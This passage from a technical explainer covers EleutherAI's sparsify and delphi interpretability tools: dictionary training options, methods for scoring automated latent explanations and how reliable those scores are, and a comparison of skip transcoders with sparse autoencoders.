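| 2 | 1, 2 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 6 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | 0.58 |

(In the last row, the other three latents have zero or negative values and add nothing.)

MultiTopK makes the larger value part of training. If L(k) is the squared error with k latents active, Gao and colleagues' version of the loss is

L(k) + L(4k)/8

For k = 2, the example gives 0.16 + 0.58/8, or about 0.23. Training can now lower the loss by making the weaker latents correct the remaining error instead of adding to it. Two terms were enough to make the error fall steadily as k rose, across the whole range Gao and colleagues tested. The dictionary also works with a fixed activation threshold in place of TopK, so the number of active latents can vary from token to token.

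Users of EleutherAI's MultiTopK dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B can choose a small k for a short list of latents to read, or a large k for a more accurate reconstruction, without training a second dictionary. These dictionaries have a slightly higher error at the original k than ordinary TopK would give.

### Spreading dictionaries over several GPUs

By default, sparsify puts a full copy of every dictionary on every GPU, and each GPU works on different text. EleutherAI describes this as simple but very memory-inefficient. A Llama 3 8B dictionary with an expansion factor of 32 has 1.07 billion weights. With Adam at full precision, each weight takes 16 bytes during training: four for the weight, four for its gradient and eight for Adam's two running averages. One dictionary therefore needs about 17 GB, and 16 of them would need about 275 GB on every GPU.

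Alternatively, each GPU can hold its own share of the dictionaries. The documented example trains one dictionary for every second layer of Llama 3 8B on a machine with eight GPUs, and needs at most 48 GB on each. Each GPU holds two of the 16 dictionaries, which take about 34 GB by the estimate above. The command also loads the language model at 8-bit precision, which takes about 8 GB instead of 16. That leaves roughly 6 of the 48 GB for the data passing through.

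Two further settings keep that data small. One accumulates gradients over eight small rounds. The other splits each round in half before encoding, because the encoder expands each token's 4,096 numbers into 131,072 values. With the 8-bit setting, the dictionaries learn from a slightly rounded version of the model, so their error may be a little higher on the original.

The number of dictionaries must be a multiple of the number of GPUs. This may explain why the v2 release for Llama 3 8B stops at layer 29. It has 16 unfinished dictionaries, and adding layer 31 would have made 17, which can't be split evenly across eight GPUs.

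A GPU can train fewer dictionaries at once when they are very wide. The one in dhruvbpai's printout has 262,144 latents and would need about 34 GB by the same estimate, so a 48 GB GPU could train only one that size at a time.

### Experimental options

Sparsify has three options that EleutherAI labels experimental. One starts training with a high k, the number of active latents, so many latents receive gradients early on, and then lowers k linearly to its final value. In the SmolLM2 experiments, EleutherAI started k at 2,304, four times the width of the input, lowered it over the first four-fifths of the run and then held it constant.

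GroupMax replaces TopK. It divides the latents into k equal groups and keeps the largest value in each. This avoids a search through the whole list, but two latents in the same group can never be active together. In the eight-latent example, GroupMax with k = 2 and groups of four would keep latents 1 and 6 and lose latent 2, raising the squared error from 0.16 to 5.77. Training a dictionary with GroupMax from the start could place latents in groups that avoid at least some of these conflicts.

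End-to-end training changes the loss to measure how the dictionary affects the language model's predictions. The library puts the dictionary's output back into the model and runs the remaining layers, because even a small error in the activations can remove something the predictions depend on. Users can choose between cross-entropy loss and KL divergence, which compares the predictions with those of the unmodified model. KL divergence seems the better choice for interpretability, because cross-entropy also rewards a dictionary for correcting the model's mistakes, and such a dictionary no longer describes the model faithfully. Another library, *e2e_sae*, also trains with KL divergence and can add the reconstruction error at later layers to the loss.

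A more radical change, called product key memory, exists only on a separate branch of the code. It replaces the encoder with two much smaller ones and gives each latent a pair of rows, one from each encoder, so 192 rows in each are enough for 192 × 192 = 36,864 latents. A latent's value is the sum of its two rows' values. EleutherAI compared this method with ordinary skip transcoders on three layers of SmolLM2, in runs about a twentieth of the normal length. It trained faster for the same number of latents, and its explanations scored slightly higher, but it needed more latents to reach the same error. Beyond a certain size, the ordinary design was both faster and more accurate. EleutherAI was unsure whether the new encoder was worth using.

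### From sae to sparsify

EleutherAI created the repository on 24 May 2024 under the MIT licence (EleutherAI, *sparsify*, 2024). The library was first called sae. An early version trained only SAEs, on the residual stream by default, and could not yet fine-tune an existing one. The name sparsify, in use by January 2025, suits a library that also trains transcoders.

The model card for the 64x Llama 3.1 8B set still uses the old import name, "sae", which the current library has replaced with "sparsify". The package to install is "eai-sparsify". The package named "sparsify" is Neural Magic's *sparsify 1.7.0* (2025), an unrelated and discontinued tool for making models run faster.

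According to piwheels' *eai-sparsify* (2025), EleutherAI published the first packaged version on 16 April 2025 and version 1.3.0 on 17 November. EleutherAI's list of repositories shows an update to sparsify on 20 April 2026, but delphi and an older project called elk have the same date, so this may have been routine upkeep across the organisation's code. Version 1.3.0 still lacked a built-in test of how much a finished dictionary worsens the language model's predictions, which had also been on the to-do list from early on.

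## How the automated explanation pipeline labels and scores latents

EleutherAI built a pipeline to label latents automatically, because a dictionary with 262,144 latents is far too large to label by hand. One language model, the explainer, writes a short explanation of when a latent is active. A second model, the scorer, then tests the explanation on new text. EleutherAI first called the software sae-auto-interp and later renamed it delphi. Paulo and colleagues tested it mainly on Google's SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, and also on EleutherAI's SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B.

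### From activations to an explanation

One of Paulo and colleagues' examples is a latent that is active on words for returning or reversing. In their standard set-up, such a latent goes through five steps:

1. Run the language model and the dictionary on 10 million tokens of text, in passages of 256 tokens, and save where each latent is active and how strongly.
2. Cut out 32-token examples that contain active tokens, and keep some of them for scoring.
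3. Show the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 examples with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed after each example.
4. The explainer writes a short description of what the marked tokens have in common, here "words for returning or reversing" or something close to it.
5. The scorer reads this explanation and uses it to judge examples that the explainer did not see.

Sparsify discards activations after use, but delphi must save them to look up examples for one latent at a time. It stores only the nonzero values. With 50 latents active per token, 10 million tokens give 500 million values for each hookpoint. In a dictionary with 131,072 latents, the average latent would be active on about 3,800 tokens.

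On RedPajama, 30% of the latents in the widest Gemma dictionaries were active on 200 tokens or fewer, compared with about 10% in dictionaries with 16,000 latents. The standard test uses 100 activating examples in addition to the 40 given to the explainer, so a latent needs 140. Average scores therefore leave out some of the rarest latents, including all those that were never active.

Most changes to the explainer's prompt made little difference. Median fuzzing scores rose from 0.73 with 10 examples to 0.76 with 40, and were 0.75 with 60. Leaving out the activation strengths lowered scores by about 0.01. Asking the explainer to reason step by step took much longer and didn't clearly help. The size of the explainer mattered more. Llama 3.1 8B had a median of 0.70, against 0.76 for the 70B model and 0.75 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Explanations that people wrote for 100 latents also had a median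 of 0.75.

### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues treat an explanation as a classifier that should let a reader separate text on which the latent is active from text on which it isn't. For detection, the scorer reads the explanation and five unmarked passages, and outputs 1 or 0 for each passage. Given the explanation "words for returning or reversing", the scorer should output 1 for "The court reversed its earlier ruling" and 0 for "The soup needs another hour" (both passages are invented here). The standard test has 100 activating examples, ten from each tenth of the latent's range of activation strengths, and 100 non-activating ones. The detection score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives about 0.5. Paulo and colleagues measured a median score of 0.51 with random explanations.

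Fuzzing tests whether the explanation picks out the right tokens. The scorer again reads five passages, this time with some tokens marked, and judges whether the marks fit the explanation. In the court example, a mark on "reversed" would be correct, but one on "earlier" would not.

Fuzzing and detection scores can differ widely. For example, the explanation for one Gemma latent described verbs that link a subject to further information. It scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the scorer could recognise such verbs once they were marked, but only 0.43 on detection, because these verbs appear in nearly any passage.

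EleutherAI has changed how it builds the incorrectly marked examples for fuzzing. In the first release, these were passages where the latent was active, but with the wrong tokens marked. The scorer, Llama 3 70B, did badly on them, and EleutherAI suspected that the task was too hard. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) reports that current delphi instead marks tokens in passages where the latent isn't active at all. This is probably easier, since the scorer can use the passage's subject to tell that the marks are wrong, and it makes fuzzing more like detection. Fuzzing scores from different versions may therefore not be comparable.

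### Surprisal, embedding and intervention

Surprisal scoring doesn't ask the scorer any questions. It measures whether reading the explanation first makes a passage x easier to predict:

v(x) = log p(x | explanation) − log p(x | "Various unrelated sentences")

If the explanation is good, v should be higher for activating passages than for non-activating ones. The score is the AUROC, which is the probability that a random activating passage has a higher v than a random non-activating one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

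Embedding scoring is simpler still. A model with 400 million parameters turns the explanation and each passage into vectors, and their cosine similarity replaces v. The score is again the AUROC. This is the fastest method if the embedding model is small, and Paulo and colleagues got similar scores with a model of 7 billion parameters.

Intervention scoring concerns what a latent does to the model's output. The pipeline adds the latent's direction to the activations while the model continues a prompt, and also generates an ordinary continuation. If z is the explanation, s the text written with the intervention and t the text written without it, the score is

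S = average of [log p(z | s) − log p(z | t)]

Here p is the probability that the scorer assigns to the explanation given the text. For example, if the explanation "numbers" has probability 0.06 given the altered text and 0.02 given the ordinary text, the pair contributes ln 3, or about 1.1.

A very strong intervention could make the model repeat a single word, which would be easy to explain but uninformative. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare interventions of equal strength, which they define as

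σ = average of KL(P ‖ P′)

where P is the model's ordinary distribution over the next token and P′ is the distribution with the intervention.

To score latents by intervention, the pipeline took 40 passages for each latent and cut each one off at the first token on which the latent was active. It used ten of these prompts to write the explanation and the other 30 to score it. The explainer was given the ten prompts and, for each, the tokens whose probability the intervention had raised most. It was not given the continuations, which were at most eight tokens long. Llama 3.1 8B was both explainer and scorer.

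### Simulation scoring and its cost

OpenAI researchers introduced the older method, simulation scoring, for neurons in 2023. The scorer predicts how active the latent is on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. This is harder than fuzzing. An explanation about web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because the scorer had to predict which part of each address the latent was active on.

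Simulation also costs more. With Llama 70B as the scorer, Paulo and colleagues put the cost per 100,000 latents at $588 for detection, $676 for fuzzing and between $3,600 and $18,700 for simulation. The four 64x dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B together have about 1.05 million latents. At these rates, scoring them all would cost about $7,100 with fuzzing and between $38,000 and $196,000 with simulation.

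EleutherAI first estimated a much lower cost of $1,300 to explain and score 1.5 million GPT-2 latents with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. But its per-latent cost figures seem to cover only one scoring prompt with five examples, while the standard test of 200 examples takes 40 such prompts.

### Agreement with people

To check the scores, Paulo and colleagues compared them with human ratings of 81 explanations, using 700 text contexts.

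| Score | Rank correlation with human ratings | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | 0.55–0.79 |
| Simulation | 0.60 | 0.43–0.73 |
| Detection | 0.59 | 0.42–0.72 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 | 0.12–0.53 |
| Embedding | 0.32 | 0.10–0.51 |

The ranges are approximate and treat the 81 explanations as independent. They overlap too much to rank fuzzing, simulation and detection confidently. Fuzzing and detection seem to agree with people about as well as simulation does and use less compute, which is the main reason to prefer them. Surprisal and embedding are probably worse but may still be useful for a quick first pass.

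The scores measure partly different things. Across 600 latents, fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.70 with simulation scores, while detection scores had a correlation of only 0.44 with them. Surprisal and embedding scores correlated most strongly with each other, at 0.79.

A latent may score low on any of these tests because it has no clear meaning or because the explainer described it badly. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) removed the explanation to separate these causes. In their intruder test, a judge sees five examples, four of which activate a latent, and has to find the one that doesn't. On 56 latents from SAEs for SmolLM2 135M, people were right 65% of the time on average, compared with 20% for random guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs.

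This is higher than the 0.69 for fuzzing, but here the people and the model did the same task, which makes agreement easier. The people were also the authors. The result still suggests that readers can often recognise what a latent responds to without a verbal description.

### Strong and weak activations

Researchers often explain a latent from the examples on which it is most active. Paulo and colleagues found that such explanations tend to be specific but miss weaker activations. They compared three ways of choosing examples for the explainer, and report these median scores:

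| Examples shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most strongly activating | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random activating | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Spread evenly over activation strengths | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

For one latent, the explainer described a buffer that separates or protects things when given the strongest examples. When given a random sample, it also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The broader explanation scored 0.93 on detection and the narrower one 0.74.

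For another latent, using a random sample led to a worse explanation. The strongest examples were about food, often leftovers, and the explanation based on them scored 0.89 on detection. The explanation based on a random sample was a vague description of prepositions and articles, and it scored 0.54, barely above chance.

The average differences are small and depend on the test. Since the scorer's examples come equally from all ten levels of activation strength, an explainer given examples from the whole range has an advantage. In detection, explanations based on the strongest examples were better at rejecting text that didn't activate the latent. They would be the better choice for someone who only cares about strong activations.

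A latent's weaker activations may also mean something different from its strongest ones. In a variant of the intruder test, all five examples activated the latent, but four came from the strongest tenth of its activations and one from the weakest tenth. Llama 3.1 70B identified the weak example 51% of the time. If most latents represented a single concept that is either present or absent, its accuracy should have been close to 20%, the rate expected from guessing.

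### SAE latents compared with neurons

Explanations of SAE latents scored much higher than those of neurons. Paulo and colleagues made the neuron activations sparser by counting only the 32 most active neurons on each token, which raised the neurons' scores slightly compared with counting 256.

| Units explained | Median fuzzing score | Median detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, residual stream SAEs, 262,144 latents | 0.81 | 0.83 |
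| Llama 3.1 8B, MLP SAEs, 262,144 latents | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top 32 neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 2 9B, residual stream SAEs, 131,000 latents | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B, SAEs with 16,000 latents | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 32 neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Random explanations | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Llama's neurons score only a little above random explanations, while the latents in EleutherAI's own dictionaries have the highest scores in the comparison. But each neuron was active more often, because far fewer neurons than latents shared the 32 places. Frequent activation makes neurons harder to summarise in a sentence, so it's hard to tell how much of this large gap comes only from the latents being active less often.

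Rarity also complicates the comparison between wide and narrow dictionaries. The rarer and more specific a latent is, the less likely a random non-activating passage is to resemble the text it activates on, so a vague explanation can score well more easily. This may partly explain the higher scores of the wider Gemma dictionaries.

EleutherAI later used the same scores to compare skip transcoders with SAEs. Chen notes that SAEs trained on random networks can score close to ordinary SAEs, so high scores alone don't show that a dictionary has found something the model learned.

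### Latents with a clear effect on the output

Some latents are hard to describe by the text that activates them but easy to describe by their effect on the model's output. For example, one latent in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words related to reputation, but its detection score was only 0.60. The latent is active where such words are likely to come next, and those contexts have little else in common. Explaining it from the input would require explaining how the model predicts those words.

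EleutherAI had seen the same problem in Pythia in its first release. One latent was active on a mix of function words and punctuation, and the explainer could not interpret it. Given the next tokens the latent promoted ("her", "she", "herself" and similar words), the explainer correctly linked the latent to female pronouns.

Paulo and colleagues found that many latents in layer 32 with low fuzzing scores had high intervention scores. Latents from the trained SAE also scored higher than random directions, especially with stronger interventions, so disturbing the model isn't enough to score well. Intervention scoring worked best in later layers, probably because they're closer to the output, and gave low scores in early layers. It complements fuzzing and detection but couldn't replace them across a whole model.

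### Why a high score can hide many false alarms

Half of the passages in the standard test activate the latent, but hardly any do in ordinary text, which affects how to interpret a score. Suppose a scorer with a given explanation accepts 80% of activating passages and 10% of the others. Its accuracy on the balanced test is (80% + 90%)/2 = 85%, which is higher than the median for any dictionary in the table.

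Now suppose that one passage in 10,000 activates the latent. In a million passages, there are

- activating passages: 100, of which the scorer flags 80
- other passages: 999,900, of which it flags 99,990
- correct flags: 80 out of 100,070, or 0.08%

So more than 99.9% of the flagged passages would be false alarms. The result depends heavily on how rare the latent is:

| Share of passages that activate the latent | Share of flagged passages that are correct |
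|---|---|
| 50% (the balanced test) | 89% |
| 1% | 7.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 0.01% | 0.08% |

The last row describes a rare latent. In a dictionary of 131,072 latents with 50 active per token, the average latent is active in at most 1.2% of 32-token passages, which is close to the second row. Even at that rate, over 90% of the flags would be wrong.

The test is also too small to identify explanations that avoid this. For half of the flags to be correct in the rarest case, the scorer could wrongly accept only about one passage in 12,500. With 100 non-activating examples, even a perfect result would only show that the false alarm rate is probably below 3%. The 10% figure is also optimistic, because Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, measured a rate of around 20% when they used explanations to predict the latents of a Pythia transcoder.

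Random passages are also easy to reject, so an explanation that is too broad can still score well. EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that is active on "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" is too broad, but the scorer would rarely make a mistake because few random passages contain "stop". An explanation that mentioned only "don't" would be too narrow, and this would be easier to detect because many of the activating examples in the test contain "won't".

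In another early test, EleutherAI had a model write ten sentences to fit each of 300 explanations of GPT-2 latents. For a substantial fraction of the explanations, the sentences didn't activate the latent. The model may have written poor sentences, but EleutherAI also suspected that the explanations left out essential context.

The scores are still useful for comparing explanations on the same test, but an accuracy of 85% doesn't mean that someone searching a corpus with the explanation would mostly find text that activates the latent.

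### Harder examples and other changes to delphi

EleutherAI has since added a way to make the test harder. According to *Automated Interpretability*, the documentation of delphi 0.1.3, users can choose non-activating examples that resemble the activating ones. Delphi embeds both kinds of passage and uses FAISS, a similarity-search library, to find the closest matches. For the "stop" latent, these would probably include other sentences with "stop", which would show that the explanation is too broad.

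This option also changes how delphi writes explanations. Delphi gives the explainer similar passages that do not activate the latent alongside those that do, so the explanation can capture what sets them apart. In the documented example, the explainer gets up to 15 activating and five non-activating passages.

The harder examples are off by default. Scores with and without them aren't comparable, because a lower score could just reflect a harder test. Similarity search also doesn't solve the problem of rare latents, because activating text still makes up a far larger share of the test than of a normal corpus.

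Delphi now reports a confusion matrix for each scorer, with counts of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. This is more useful than a single accuracy figure because users can combine the false alarm rate with the latent's real frequency, as in the calculation above. Delphi also reports F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of activating passages found. On a balanced test, however, F1 is misleading for rare latents in the same way as accuracy.

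The default explainer is still Llama 3.1 70B, compressed to 4 bits per weight. The default text is now a sample of SmolLM2's training data instead of RedPajama. Delphi can load Google's Gemma dictionaries as well as those trained with sparsify. Its Apache 2.0 licence permits commercial use.

### How much the scores depend on the test

Chen found that fuzzing examples can reveal the right answer without the explanation. In current delphi, every wrongly marked 32-token passage has a mark at index 24, while only 4.3% of the correctly marked passages had one there. A rule that accepts a passage whenever index 24 is unmarked was 97.8% accurate on examples that Chen built for 50 GPT-2 latents.

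Language models don't seem to rely much on such clues. Chen took fuzzing tests from Neuronpedia, which uses a modified version of sae-auto-interp, and rearranged the marks so that their number and position no longer helped. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B changed by only 0.1 percentage points, from 86.1%. The marks therefore probably don't inflate existing scores from this model. The flaw would matter more if someone trained a scorer on these examples, because the scorer could learn the shortcut and ignore the explanation.

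A more practical problem is that a single latent's score can change a great deal when the test is repeated. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored about 250 latents each from SAEs for Pythia 160M and Apertus 8B, another open language model. They changed one part of the process at a time and measured what share of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between latents. A value of 1 means the change had no effect, and they consider anything below 0.5 poor.

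| What changed | Detection: Pythia | Detection: Apertus | Fuzzing: Pythia | Fuzzing: Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the explanation | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Explainer model | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Random choice of examples | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Source of the text | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

They conclude that detection is the most stable of the scores they tested and that fuzzing is unreliable, which seems at odds with fuzzing's good agreement with human ratings. But a low stability value can also mean that the latents all had similar scores, so that small changes reorder them. Fuzzing also did better than detection when only the choice of examples changed.

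Average scores were much steadier, with Pythia's mean detection score staying between 0.655 and 0.688 across four sources of text. But the ten latents with the highest detection scores on one sample overlapped with the top ten on another only about as much as expected by chance. The scores are therefore better for comparing whole dictionaries than for picking out the most interpretable latents. For such a comparison, both dictionaries must be scored with the same text, explainer and scoring method, because van der Ben and colleagues found that these choices together affected scores more than the type of SAE did.

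### The published explanations

Paulo and colleagues released explanations for five groups of dictionaries:

- Gemma 2 9B: residual stream and MLP SAEs with 16,000 latents, and residual stream SAEs with 131,000
- Llama 3.1 8B: residual stream and MLP SAEs with 262,144 latents

These groups contain about 7.9 million latents if they cover every layer that has a dictionary. Only about 1 million of those latents belong to EleutherAI's own Llama dictionaries. There must be fewer explanations than latents, because some latents were never active.

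Users can search the Llama explanations on Neuronpedia, but the option to run new text through the dictionaries is switched off on its *Multi TopK SAE for Llama3.1-8B* page. To test an explanation on their own sentences, users have to download the dictionary and run it themselves.

Paulo and colleagues also used the explanations to compare layers. They matched each latent in a 16,000-latent Gemma dictionary with one in the next layer's dictionary, choosing the pairing that made the directions most alike overall, and compared the meanings of the paired explanations. Neighbouring layers had similar explanations in the residual stream, but less similar ones in the MLPs. They therefore recommend that people with limited computing power train wide dictionaries on a few residual stream layers instead of narrow ones on every layer. EleutherAI's 64x release for Llama 3.1 8B, which has wide dictionaries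 for only two layers, fits this advice.

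## Skip transcoders compared with sparse autoencoders

Explanation scores vary less for whole dictionaries than for single latents, so they are better suited to comparing designs. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo and colleagues used them to compare SAEs with transcoders trained on the same model and data, and found that the transcoders' latents were easier to explain. The paper also introduced the skip transcoder, which adds a linear path from the MLP's input to its output. The added path made the transcoder reproduce the MLP's output more accurately without affecting how interpretable the latents were.

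### The added linear path

A skip transcoder computes

f(x) = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + Wskip x + b₂

where x is the MLP's input and f(x) should match the MLP's output. W₁ and W₂ are the encoder and decoder (E and D in the earlier formulas), and b₁ and b₂ are learned offsets. Without the term Wskip x, this is an ordinary transcoder. TopK doesn't apply to the skip path, so every entry of the input can affect every entry of the output on every token.

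Training starts with the decoder W₂ and the skip matrix Wskip at zero, so the first output is b₂ for every input. The encoder weights have to start nonzero, because otherwise no latent would be active and the decoder would get no gradient. The first update changes only W₂, Wskip and b₂, because the encoder's gradient passes through the decoder, which is still zero.

The skip matrix is small compared with the rest of the dictionary. For Pythia 160M with 32,768 latents, the numbers of weights are

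- encoder and decoder: 2 × 768 × 32,768 = 50,331,648
- skip matrix: 768 × 768 = 589,824, or about 1.2% as many

In general, the ratio is 1 divided by twice the expansion factor. For Llama 3.2 1B, with a width of 2,048 and 131,072 latents, it is 0.8%.

The skip path's share of the weights that contribute to the output for a single token is larger than these percentages. With k = 32, the active latents have 32 encoder rows and 32 decoder columns, or 49,152 weights. The skip path uses all 589,824 of its weights for every token, 12 times as many.

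### Why a few latents cannot follow an MLP

The argument for the skip path is based on rank, the number of independent directions in which a matrix can change its output. While the same k latents stay active, the sparse part of a transcoder is a linear map (plus a constant) built from k encoder rows and k decoder columns, so its rank is at most k. With k = 32 and a width of 768, the input can move slightly in at least 736 independent directions without changing the sparse part's output.

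An MLP's local linear map, or Jacobian, has no such limit on its rank. It combines contributions from nearly all of the MLP's neurons, because a smooth activation function rarely has a slope of exactly zero. In Pythia 160M, its rank can be as high as 768. The skip path gives the transcoder a high-rank map that is the same for every token, so the latents only have to supply what differs from token to token.

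A two-dimensional example shows the benefit of the skip path. Suppose an MLP halves its input and, if the first entry is above 1, adds the excess to the second entry. It maps x = (3, 1) to (1.5, 0.5 + 2) = (1.5, 2.5). A skip transcoder can reproduce this MLP exactly with one latent. The skip matrix halves the input, and the latent adds the excess when the first entry is above 1. Without the skip path, a transcoder with k = 1 could only produce outputs that lie along one of its decoder directions. Half of x can point in any direction, so the transcoder would need a separate latent for each one.

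However, rank counts directions without measuring how strongly the MLP responds in each, so 32 latents could follow an MLP well if it responded strongly in only 32 directions and barely in the rest. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) measured how closely the local maps of transcoders match those of MLPs in Google's Gemma 3 models, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder scored about 0.3. In late layers, the same number of the MLP's own most active neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher, which was most of the way to the best possible score for a map of that rank. That best score is therefore probably well below 1, as the rank argument predicts. But the transcoder scored well below it too, so limited rank explains only part of the mismatch.

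Google DeepMind uses the same skip term in its second set of Gemma dictionaries. The *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (2025) justifies it with Dunefsky and colleagues' idea that MLPs behave partly linearly despite their nonlinear function.

### The controlled comparison

Paulo and colleagues trained the dictionaries on about 8 billion tokens, using several values of k, and scored explanations for about 500 latents. The SAEs read and reconstructed MLP outputs, so all the designs had the same target. These are the results for two of the models:

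| Model | Dictionary | Fuzzing score | Cross-entropy loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M, k = 32 | SAE | 74.6% | 1.10% |
| Pythia 160M, k = 32 | Transcoder | 85.4% | 1.23% |
| Pythia 160M, k = 32 | Skip transcoder | 86.4% | 0.73% |
| Gemma 2 2B | SAE | 80.5% | 1.60% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Skip transcoder | 84.6% | 0.53% |

On Pythia 160M, replacing the SAE with a transcoder raised the fuzzing score, a measure of interpretability, by 10.8 points. Adding the skip path raised it by only one more point, which could be chance. If each average covers 500 latents whose scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of the difference between two averages is about 0.9 points.

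The gain in accuracy came from the skip path. The plain transcoder increased the loss by 1.23%, compared with 1.10% for the SAE. This is expected, because the SAE only has to compress the MLP output it receives, while the transcoder has to predict that output from the MLP's input. With the skip path, the increase fell to 0.73%, a third less than with the SAE. Transcoders trained without a skip path should therefore give better explanations than SAEs, but not a more faithful copy of the MLP.

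On Gemma, a larger model, the fuzzing gain was much smaller, at 4.1 points, but the loss increase fell by two-thirds. This comparison changes the design and adds the skip path at the same time, so it can't show how much each contributed.

It's less clear why the transcoder latents were easier to explain. They may correspond to simpler steps in the computation. But they also read the MLP's input instead of its output, and the input may be more closely tied to the current token, which would make marked tokens easier to recognise. SAEs trained on the MLP's input would help separate these explanations. In the earlier blind test by Dunefsky and colleagues, the two kinds of latent were about equally interpretable. That test used a different model, the older sparsity penalty and a yes-or-no judgement, so it doesn't contradict the fuzzing scores, but it does suggest that the size of the advantage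 depends on how researchers measure it.

### Sparse probing and absorption

Paulo and colleagues also compared the designs on two tests that need no written explanations, and the results were similar for SAEs and transcoders.

Sparse probing tests whether a few latents are enough to recognise a known concept, such as the sentiment of a review. The researcher picks the latents whose activity differs most between positive and negative examples and trains a simple classifier on them. If one latent is enough, the dictionary seems to have a latent for that concept.

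Absorption is a failure in which a specific latent activates in place of a general one on some inputs. For example, a latent may be active on most words that start with "s" but not on "snake", because a separate latent for snakes already encodes the first letter. Anyone who relied on the general latent would miss such exceptions, and its explanation would be wrong in ways that are hard to predict. Transcoders seem to have this problem about as much as SAEs do.

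The similar probing results are weaker evidence than they look, because a probe can succeed with units that mainly represent something else. Shabalin and Piotrowski used probes on neurons to detect 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", and found an average AUROC of 0.988. But the text that most activated the best single neuron for each pair in Gemma 3 4B almost never contained that pair.

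Raw neurons also did better than skip transcoders on a standard set of 113 probing tasks. Shabalin and Piotrowski treated the positive and negative activations of a neuron as two separate units and compared them with two published skip transcoders. These are the average AUROC scores with a single unit:

| Model | Neurons | Skip transcoder | Tasks won by neurons | Tasks won by transcoder | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
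| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.861 | 0.817 | 83 | 6 | 24 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.872 | 0.802 | 87 | 8 | 18 |

So a tie between SAEs and transcoders on sparse probing doesn't show that either design finds concepts that the neurons lack.

These two skip transcoders come from a collection published under the name "mntss", not from EleutherAI's January 2025 release. In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) list a transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B, probably the same one, among those they trained. They describe it as using a threshold at zero, but Shabalin and Piotrowski found that it leaves 99% of the variance unexplained that way and only 15% with TopK. EleutherAI also hosts a *Llama-3.2-1B-mntss-skip-transcoder*, so the groups may have shared files. The test therefore covers the skip design, but not necessarily dictionaries trained with EleutherAI's recipe.

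### Whether to stop training SAEs on MLP outputs

Paulo and colleagues advise interpretability researchers to move from SAEs on MLP outputs to transcoders. The evidence supports this advice for someone who wants to explain what an MLP computes. In the results above, the skip transcoders had higher fuzzing scores and lower loss increases than the SAEs, and they did about as well on probing and absorption. They also need only slightly more weights.

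The comparison didn't include SAEs on the residual stream, the default hookpoint in sparsify, so the advice doesn't extend to them. In EleutherAI's earlier tests on Llama 3.1 8B, residual stream SAEs scored two points higher than MLP SAEs on fuzzing. That gap is small compared with the transcoders' 10.8-point advantage on Pythia 160M, but it comes from a different model, and the transcoders' advantage was much smaller on Gemma 2 2B.

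A transcoder can't directly replace a residual stream SAE, because the residual stream isn't a component with its own input and output. A transcoder could learn to predict the stream after a layer from the stream before it, but most of the stream passes through a layer unchanged, so the skip path would probably produce most of the prediction and the latents would describe only what the layer adds. Someone who wants to know everything the model represents at that point would still need an SAE.

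SAEs on MLP outputs still have some uses that transcoders don't. For example, if an experiment alters an MLP's output directly, an SAE can decompose the altered vector. A transcoder takes only the MLP's input, so its latents would not change.

### What the skip path leaves unexplained

The skip path has no latents, and delphi generates no explanations for it. Some of the improvement in accuracy may therefore come from moving part of the computation out of the labelled latents and into a matrix that nobody has interpreted. Paulo and colleagues respond that the skip path doesn't make the latents less interpretable, but this doesn't explain what the matrix does. A simple check would be to set all the latents to zero and measure how much of the MLP's output the skip path can predict alone.

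The skip path is at least easy to trace because it is linear. If an earlier latent writes the direction d into the residual stream, the skip path of a later transcoder maps d to Wskip d, apart from the rescaling that the model applies before each MLP. Researchers can therefore calculate how the earlier latent affects later ones through the skip path without looking at any text.

This suggested an alternative to cross-layer transcoders with fewer parameters. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent can write to the outputs of its own layer's MLP and all later ones, which requires a separate decoder for each of those layers. A skip path would pass a latent's effect on to later layers with only one extra matrix per layer. Researchers from five organisations tested the idea in *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), a report led by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath. Shabalin and Paulo, two of the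 three people who introduced skip transcoders, co-wrote the part on training transcoders.

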